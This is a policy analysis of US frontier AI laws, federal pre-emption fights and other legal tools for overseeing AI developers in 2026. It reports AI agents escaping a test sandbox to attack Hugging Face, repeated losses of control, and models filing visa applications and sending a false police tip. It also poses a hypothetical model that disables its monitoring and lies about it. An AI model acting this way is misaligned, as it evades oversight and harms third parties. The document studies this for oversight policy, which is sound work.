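SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates the status of "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria and application requirements. The agency must also set out how it will suspend or remove organisations for conflicts of interest, misrepresentations or poor cybersecurity. These organisations, like auditors in Illinois, can take payment from the companies they assess as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.

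SB 813 does not require developers to hire an auditor, but a company that expects lawsuits might pay for an audit to help show that it was careful. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls California's law a first-in-the-nation framework for independent assessments. That description is fair for how California will select its verifiers, but Illinois had made audits mandatory two months earlier.

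AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. An earlier version also limited the disclosure of confidential information and banned retaliation against whistleblowers, according to the legislative summary in LegiList's *AB 1405*. The registry holds auditors to rules of conduct, while designation as an approved verifier under SB 813 indicates that the state considers an organisation good at assessing AI risk.

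Illinois developers must start hiring auditors in January 2028, the same month California's criteria are due to be published, so the first auditors in Illinois may have no California designation. Newsom has since ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws, according to Random Lengths News. Recommendations he released in November would make independent testing compulsory, but they are not law.

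### One developer in three states

Alder, an invented company, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and offers it in all three states. Its revenue was $300 million in 2027 and $600 million in 2028. The model is over the compute threshold in each state, so Alder is a frontier developer throughout. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, because that status depends on revenue in the previous calendar year.

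| Duty | In 2028, after a year with $300 million in revenue | In 2029, after a year with $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | All three states |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts, in all three states | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | None | All three states |
| Critical safety incidents | All three states | All three states |
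| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, in California and Illinois | Also an anonymous internal channel in those states |
| Registration and fees | None | New York and Illinois |
| Independent audit | None | Illinois |
| Fines for breaking these duties | None in the three Acts | Up to $1 million for a first violation in each state |

Suppose that at noon on 1 March 2028, Alder's engineers discover that the model has been disabling their monitoring software and lying about it, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Alder must inform New York and Illinois by noon on 4 March and California by 16 March. If it tells none of them, it breaks all three laws, but none of their fines applies to a company of its size. An attorney general would have to seek a remedy under another law. A fired whistleblower could still sue Alder in California.

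If the same thing happened a year later, Alder could face fines of up to $3 million across the three states, which is 0.5% of its revenue. A second unreported incident could cost it up to $7 million more, because New York and Illinois triple their maximum fines. Alder's duty to hire an auditor in Illinois would begin on 1 April 2029, because a newly large developer gets 90 days before the duty applies.

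Alder would count as large if it belonged to a group of companies with another $250 million in revenue, because the combined total of $550 million would exceed the threshold.

SB 1047 would have covered Alder at either level of revenue, because its model would cost about $140 million to train at the price Heim and Koessler used. The company would have needed a shutdown capability before training and a yearly audit from the start. If a violation hurt someone, the maximum penalty would have been $14 million for the first violation and $42 million for any later one.

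### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but its first official reports are not due until January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will then start publishing information each year about the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General will do the same for reports from whistleblowers. New York's first report is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

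California's reports will combine incidents and leave out names. If Brookings is right that the law covers only five to eight large companies, officials may have to be quite vague to avoid identifying anyone. Incident reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't use it to get the originals.

A low number of incidents is not proof that little went wrong, because the definition is narrow. The reports also don't have to cover whether developers followed their frameworks. A lawsuit would be the clearest public sign of a violation, because the Attorney General has to go to court to collect a fine. The office has no auditor to alert it, so it depends on whistleblowers, incident reports and what companies publish.

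Outsiders can do some of the checking themselves. They could adapt the yes-or-no method that Wang and colleagues applied to the 2023 White House commitments to check whether each framework covers all ten topics and whether each model's report came out on time. They could also compare successive versions of a framework to see whether a company had weakened a promise without explaining why. But they can't see whether a company protects its model weights as its framework describes. In California, they will largely have to trust the company on that until the first Illinois audits, due to start in 2028.

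## Can the federal government override state laws?

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a statute, but has not done so. A president can't override them by executive order, but can have government lawyers challenge them in court, attach conditions to some federal money and ask Congress to act. President Trump's administration has done all three since December 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act remain law.

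### How pre-emption works

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so a valid federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress sometimes explicitly limits what states can regulate, and Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives two examples. Congress barred states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services, and the Clean Air Act largely stops them from setting emissions limits for new cars without a federal waiver. Courts can also find a conflict that Congress did not mention, for instance when a company can't obey both laws at once. A federal agency's rules can override state law too, but only on subjects Congress has put under the agency's control.

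The law firm Taft points out in *Executive Order 14365* that Trump's December 2025 order did not overturn any state law, because executive orders direct federal agencies, not states.

A federal statute can set a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report a critical safety incident. If that were a floor, New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines, but meeting California's 15-day deadline would no longer be enough. If it were a ceiling, seven days would be the rule everywhere, and New York could not require earlier reports. A moratorium can go further by suspending state rules without replacing them with a federal rule.

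### The moratorium the Senate rejected

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. They put it in a budget bill, the easiest route open to them because the Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

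*A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports at least two failed attempts in Congress to override state AI laws before the president acted. One approach was to withhold some federal funds from states that enforced their AI laws.

### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He argued in it that a patchwork of 50 state regimes burdens companies, especially start-ups, and that his administration had to curb the most onerous laws until Congress set a national standard. The order assigns six main tasks.

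| Task | Who does it | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to sue states | Attorney General | 10 January 2026 | Announced 9 January |
| List "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| Deny some broadband money to states on the list | Commerce Department | 11 March 2026, for the policy notice | Depends on the list |
| Consider a federal disclosure standard that overrides state laws | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the list | Depends on the list |
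| Explain when the ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 | Proposed in July; not final by mid-October |
| Recommend a law to Congress | White House advisers | None | Published 20 March |

Two of the other tasks depend on the Commerce Department's list. The department had still not released it when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, after the Justice Department joined that case in late April. A listed state would lose only broadband money meant for purposes other than building networks, and only as far as federal law allows, so it could keep its law if it were willing to forgo that money.

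The FCC's disclosure standard may be the greatest threat to laws like SB 53, which mostly require developers to publish and report information. But the commission regulates communications networks, and it would have to show that Congress gave it power over AI models. According to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), 24 state attorneys general from both parties have opposed FCC action, citing the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states any powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government.

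The FTC's theory is narrower and concerns state laws that make a model change truthful answers, which the commission might treat as forcing companies to deceive their customers. SB 53 requires developers to describe their risks but does not dictate a model's answers, so the theory would barely affect it even if courts agreed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

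The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and government use of AI only from the legislation Trump's advisers were to draft. The task force can still challenge these laws.

### What the White House and Congress proposed next

The recommendations to Congress in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) are nonbinding, as *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) stresses. If Congress adopted them, states would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children and consumers, their zoning powers, and control of their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate AI development and could not penalise a developer when someone else used its model to break the law.

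For frontier models, the framework recommends that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand the models and plan for their dangers, in consultation with developers. It opposes creating a federal body to write AI rules, and doesn't propose that developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents or hire auditors. If Congress followed the framework exactly, SB 53's main duties would probably disappear without similar ones to replace them.

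On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a House draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have imposed federal duties on large developers and barred states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. If the ban had begun that July, Illinois could not have required its first audits in January 2028.

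House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge other state measures in court. Their worry was reasonable, because it is hard to say where development ends. If a state required companies to test chatbots for children before launch, a company could argue that the state was regulating model development.

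Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its original clause, which would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the core of the state frontier laws, so the clause would have worked much like a ceiling on state regulation. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version that would instead set a floor, which state laws could exceed.

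If Congress sets a federal floor, which lets states keep more protective laws, it still has to explain how to compare a state law with the federal one. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that kill someone, while the federal rule allows three days but also covers stolen model weights. Neither law is clearly more protective, and a company could spend years in court arguing over which one it had to follow.

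### What the task force has done in court

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The memo creating its AI Litigation Task Force listed several grounds for suing states, including interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal regulations, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The department has instead supported Elon Musk's company xAI in two cases about other kinds of law.

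On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to challenge Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI argued that the law forced it to change what its model Grok expresses and regulated conduct outside Colorado, according to The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*.

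The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April with a different argument, based on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, such as races, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Jenner & Block notes that the department's announcement did not mention the task force and that its complaint did not mention effects on other states, so it is unclear whether even this case was the task force's work.

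No court has ruled on these arguments. On 27 April the judge approved an agreed pause on enforcement, and in May Colorado replaced the law with a milder one that relies more on notices to consumers. The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) says the pause also covers the new law. It protects companies from enforcement over anything they do up to 14 days after the judge rules on a request for an injunction. xAI need not file that request until Colorado finishes its regulations. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but if the judge ruled on 1 June that year, the state could not pursue violations from before 16 June.

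The second case is about Minnesota's ban on AI tools that turn pictures of real people into sexual images. xAI sued in July, claiming the ban violates free speech, and the Justice Department filed in its support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to block the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* attributes the decision mainly to xAI's delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm, so the ruling is weak evidence of how courts will treat the free-speech argument. xAI has appealed.

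The equal-protection claim wouldn't work against SB 53, because the law has nothing to do with discrimination. A free-speech claim is more plausible. In a separate case that doesn't involve the Justice Department, xAI is challenging a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, warns that similar arguments could be raised against future transparency requirements. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, so compelled speech is the more serious argument against it.

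A 2023 Supreme Court decision makes it harder to challenge a state AI law based on interstate commerce. The Court rejected a challenge to California's restrictions on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farms were in other states. A state law is not invalid merely because it affects other states, but a developer could still try to prove that the burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs the benefit to the state.

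The claim that federal regulations already displace SB 53 is the weakest, because there is no binding federal regulation on frontier safety for the law to conflict with. The Commerce Department never finalised its 2024 reporting rule, and the Trump administration chose voluntary testing arrangements.

The administration has had more success before bills become law. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter had no legal force, but it may well have mattered to Utah's legislators because it came from a president of their own party.

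### Would one national rule be better?

Supporters of a single rule argue first that it would save money. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group, using its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which the group counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone, so it does not show the cost of the three laws that apply to a handful of frontier developers.

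Matt Schruers, who runs the association, gave better examples of real conflict at a debate reported by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so. He also said that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most.

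Neither problem is serious in the frontier laws so far, because their main duties overlap. The separate filings and fees in New York and Illinois are a nuisance for a company with over $500 million in revenue, but hardly a reason to leave either state. The Illinois audit costs more, but it adds a duty without conflicting with any other state's law. The heaviest duties don't apply to small businesses.

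The states have also been converging. According to *The new frontier*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, New York abandoned an approach that differed markedly from California's. Fiefia's bill in Utah used California's compute and revenue thresholds and its 15-day deadline.

The cost argument is weak with three similar laws, but it would be much stronger with 20 that differed more. Three attorneys general might interpret the same definition differently, New York's new office can add reporting duties, and each new state may add its own requirements, as Utah's bill did with a child protection plan for chatbots.

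National security is the better argument for federal control. If foreign spies steal a model, California's emergency office can do little, but federal agencies can investigate the spies and warn other developers. The White House is also right that frontier development crosses state lines. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

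But these are reasons to pass a federal safety law, not to remove the state laws before one exists. Had the 2025 moratorium passed, California probably could not today enforce its requirement that developers report critical safety incidents, and no federal law would have replaced it. A temporary freeze carries a similar risk. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said, and states could not fill the gaps if the freeze's federal duties proved too weak.

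Alan Butler, the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. This would give companies most of the consistency they want, since states would have less reason to add their own rules. Schruers's members might reasonably answer that states could still add them. But AI changes so quickly that the remaining inconsistency is worth accepting, at least until a federal regulator has shown that it can keep its rules up to date.

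### The legal position in December 2026

A frontier developer must obey SB 53 now, and the New York and Illinois laws from 1 January 2027. Trump's order, the White House framework and the FTC's proposed statement do not exempt it from any of these laws. A developer that ignored a state law because it expected a federal override would risk being fined.

The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for mandatory safety testing and a ban on pre-empting state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). Democrats will have the votes to block a federal law that stops states from setting stricter rules, but Trump can veto one that sets minimum standards and lets states go further.

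## What can officials do under laws not written for AI?

Officials can use older laws to investigate, sue or exclude an AI developer. These laws apply when frontier developers make claims to customers, sell to the government or, in Anthropic's case, sell shares to the public. Federal and state officials used several of them in 2026. Some are powerful, but none sets a standard for how safe a model must be before release.

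### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If a developer advertised that it monitored its AI agents around the clock but switched the monitoring off on weekends, that would probably be deceptive even if the agents behaved perfectly. If the developer had said nothing about monitoring, the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, which is usually harder.

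The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, which a court can enforce. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* cites an unnamed source who said the subpoenas cover marketing materials and documents about security incidents and safeguards. Investigators could compare the marketing with the other documents to find claims that a company knew were false. The source also said the FTC planned to seek testimony from top executives.

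Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC had not said whether it had found violations. The FTC does not appear to have announced any since.

FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). But in a general section 5 case, the commission usually has to obtain an order first, often through a settlement, and can then seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook, for example, settled a privacy case in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the settlement.

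Such an order could do a lot for safety. The FTC's settlements over poor data security have often required companies to get an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. A similar order against OpenAI would amount to a federal audit requirement for one company, and Congress has never imposed one on the whole industry.

The commission still has to connect its case to consumers, which is fairly easy if a chatbot misleads a customer but harder if an agent in a laboratory breaks into another company's computers. The inquiry also depends on an administration with mixed views. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, and Trump called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX" the same month the FTC confirmed its investigation.

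### State attorneys general

State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer-protection laws without waiting for the federal government. Most of the suits against OpenAI concern what ChatGPT tells its users. The Florida Attorney General sued the company and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence. Eight attorneys general filed another consumer-protection suit in October.

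Attorney General Rob Bonta filed California's suit against OpenAI on 16 November over how the company develops and tests its models. The suit followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims.

The first relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without authorisation.

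The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community, such as a factory whose fumes spread over a town. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing could harm businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value.

The nuisance claim matters because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI said. It could cover dangerous testing by a company that made no safety promises and so might escape a deception claim. A judge can also order a company to stop a nuisance before the worst harm occurs. However, courts disagree about how broadly the doctrine applies. A California appeals court used it in 2017 to hold companies liable for promoting lead paint, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to an opioid manufacturer.

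Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, although Bonta can enforce that law too. SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident may be one reason.

The suit seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from any misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the penalties would total $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation. If a court found that each defendant had misled a million people, the penalties would total $5 billion.

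An order to change how OpenAI tests its agents would probably improve safety more than a fine would, because a judge could punish the company for disobeying the order. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) confirms that Anthropic and Meta have also reported hacking by their systems. OpenAI's complaint is reasonable, but it is a weak defence because it is harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable if everyone in the industry knew about the problem. OpenAI also points to its actions since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

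California Attorney General Rob Bonta has some leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over its rivals, because he approved its restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement. The agreement included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review each model's safety and security (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, citing Politico).

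California also has a financial reason to go easy on the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

### Congress

Congress can demand documents and testimony because it needs information to write laws. Each chamber gives this power to its committees, which issue subpoenas through their chair or by a majority vote. Members of the minority can write to a company, but they can't make it answer.

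House Democratic committee leaders made such a request in 2026, while still in the minority. They asked five frontier developers to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. The deadline is shorter than New York's 72 hours, but a company that ignores the request breaks no law. White House counsel Will Scharf made the same point in November about other letters, in which Democrats told Trump's relatives and officials to preserve documents. He replied that the Democrats were not yet in the majority and could not compel compliance.

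In January 2027 Democrats will take control of committees, hearing schedules and subpoenas in both houses of Congress. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats' oversight agenda includes AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. It is less clear which committee will lead, because some incoming chairs oppose a special panel on AI that would take over part of their work. Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, will lose these powers.

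Even a majority can't turn the 48-hour request into a rule on its own. A subpoena requires particular documents or testimony by a set date. A committee could subpoena every incident report from 2026 and issue another subpoena for later reports, but a lasting duty to report new incidents would need a statute.

A company that defies a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it may be reluctant to help Democrats investigate companies that work with the president. A committee can seek a court order instead, but that may take years.

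Executive Order 14438, which Trump signed on 20 November, requires government contractors, including AI developers, to tell the White House immediately about congressional requests concerning their work for the executive branch or communications with it. They must also withhold anything the administration considers privileged. Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026) reports that agencies must consider cancelling the contracts of companies that don't comply, or barring them from future work. Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026) notes that executive privilege is far from absolute and that disputes over it can be long and messy.

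A congressional committee might subpoena a developer with defence contracts for its emails with the NSA about the review of a new model. If the White House claimed executive privilege over the emails, the developer would have to choose between risking contempt and risking its contracts. The White House would have a much weaker claim over the logs of an agent that escaped from the developer's own test environment, because those logs don't record government deliberations.

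### The Pentagon against Anthropic

As a customer, the government can decline to buy a model or negotiate the terms on which it uses one. Procurement law also lets it exclude a supplier whose products might endanger government systems. In 2026 the Pentagon used two such laws against Anthropic after a dispute over the company's restrictions on its models.

Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon asked it to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

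The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what happened next. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel its services. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. After Anthropic refused, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

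Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results.

| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Decision | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it acted because contract talks had failed |
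| Should Anthropic have had more chance to respond first? | Yes | No, the matter was urgent |
| Present state | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force |

The California judge found that the government's entire rationale came from a four-page memorandum. The government had largely abandoned its argument that Anthropic could access a model after the military deployed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining objection was that it didn't trust the company.

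The appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. They wrote that the question under the statute was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

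The majority was right that the military needs to know whether its software will refuse a task. But every developer shapes its model through training and can usually update it, so the same reasoning could justify calling almost any of them a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could have met its need by buying another company's model. The officials' professed fear of sabotage is also hard to believe because, as the California judge found, they kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately afterwards.

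Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one probably will, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

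For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other agencies can still buy it. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian news report, says that Anthropic puts its lost business at billions of dollars, though no court has confirmed the figure.

By that estimate, Anthropic lost far more for keeping two restrictions on its models than it could be fined for a violation of any state frontier law. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned the appeals court that this could discourage developers from adopting safeguards. The government could instead use its buying power to encourage safeguards, for instance by buying only models that pass independent safety tests, though a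 developer could avoid that condition by giving up government customers.

### What investors must be told

A company that offers shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describing the material risks of the investment, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Anthropic filed one in October 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share.

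For a frontier developer, material risks could include losing government contracts, being sued over an agent's actions, or having to delay a model because it is unsafe. Private lawsuits help enforce the duty to disclose these risks. If a registration statement left out a serious incident and the shares fell from $83 to $60 when the news came out, an investor who had bought at $83 could generally sue the company for $23 a share without proving intent to deceive. The company could reduce that amount by showing that something else caused part of the fall.

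Public companies must also keep investors informed after they list. In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule giving them four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after deciding it is material. The rule defines an incident as something that endangers the company's own systems or information, so it might not apply if a developer's agent broke into somebody else's computers. The developer might still have to discuss the resulting lawsuits in its regular reports.

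Securities law protects investors, whose interests can differ sharply from the public's. A developer that warns investors its models could help someone cause a catastrophe may lawfully sell them shares and then release the models. It also has little reason to tell investors about a danger that would mostly harm other people and cost the company nothing.

### Is existing law enough?

Bonta summarised the law as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". If he is right, new AI laws may seem unnecessary. General laws do have advantages. Consumer-protection and nuisance law have no compute threshold, so they can reach a small company that SB 53 would miss. They also apply to dangers that legislators didn't foresee. Bonta's investigation has already produced a figure of more than 80 losses of control, which is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

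But these powers serve different purposes, and few of them let an official stop a dangerous model.

| Power | When officials can use it | Whether it can stop a model | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | After a deceptive claim, or when a practice harms or is likely to harm consumers | Possibly, through an order | Consumers |
| State attorneys general | After a violation of state law, or when a public nuisance exists | Possibly, through a court order | Consumers and the public |
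| Congressional committees | Whenever the majority chooses | No | The public, indirectly |
| Procurement | When officials find a risk to government systems | Only in government work | The government |
| Securities law | When a company sells shares or misleads investors | No | Investors |

Timing is a serious weakness of these laws. California sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and by then OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra. A court can act before harm occurs, but only if an official first learns of the danger and gathers enough evidence to persuade a judge. None of these laws requires developers to send officials regular reports on dangerous capabilities.

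The Commerce Department moved much faster in June 2026, when its restriction on foreign nationals' access led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days. The focus on foreigners suggests that the department relied on export-control law, under which giving a foreign national controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Export controls target foreign access, so they would be a poor way to deal with a model that is dangerous when Americans use it.

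Existing law can also help prevent harm, because the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand. This works reasonably well for ordinary harms, which companies can predict and pay for, but less well for a catastrophe that would cost more than the developer is worth, because the company can't lose more than it has. A developer also can't easily tell how much testing would satisfy a court, since judges have barely begun to apply these laws to frontier models.

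California's advisers don't seem to think existing law is enough. In the week that Bonta sued, a panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom recommended letting state officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also wanted the state to license auditors, and perhaps to assign them to developers so that companies could no longer choose their own.

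## What did oversight achieve in the incidents of 2026?

The public learned very little about the best-known AI incidents of 2026 through oversight laws, and mostly had to rely on the companies involved and the organisations their agents had affected. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had filed visa applications on a live government website and sent a false tip to the police. No AI law seems to have required that disclosure either.

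### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, and announced it on 16 July without naming the attacker. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and publicly confirmed this the next day, according to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*.

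OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The company said it was sharing early findings to help others defend themselves. It also told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

OpenAI publicly disclosed its role within about a day of discovering it, much faster than the 15 days SB 53 allows for incidents the law does cover. But OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended, four days after the victim's announcement.

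Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting earlier irregular activity in May. Reuters later linked the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website that month, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The attack clearly falls outside three of SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident.

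| What SB 53 covers | What happened | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights, resulting in death or injury | No reported theft of weights, death or injury | No |
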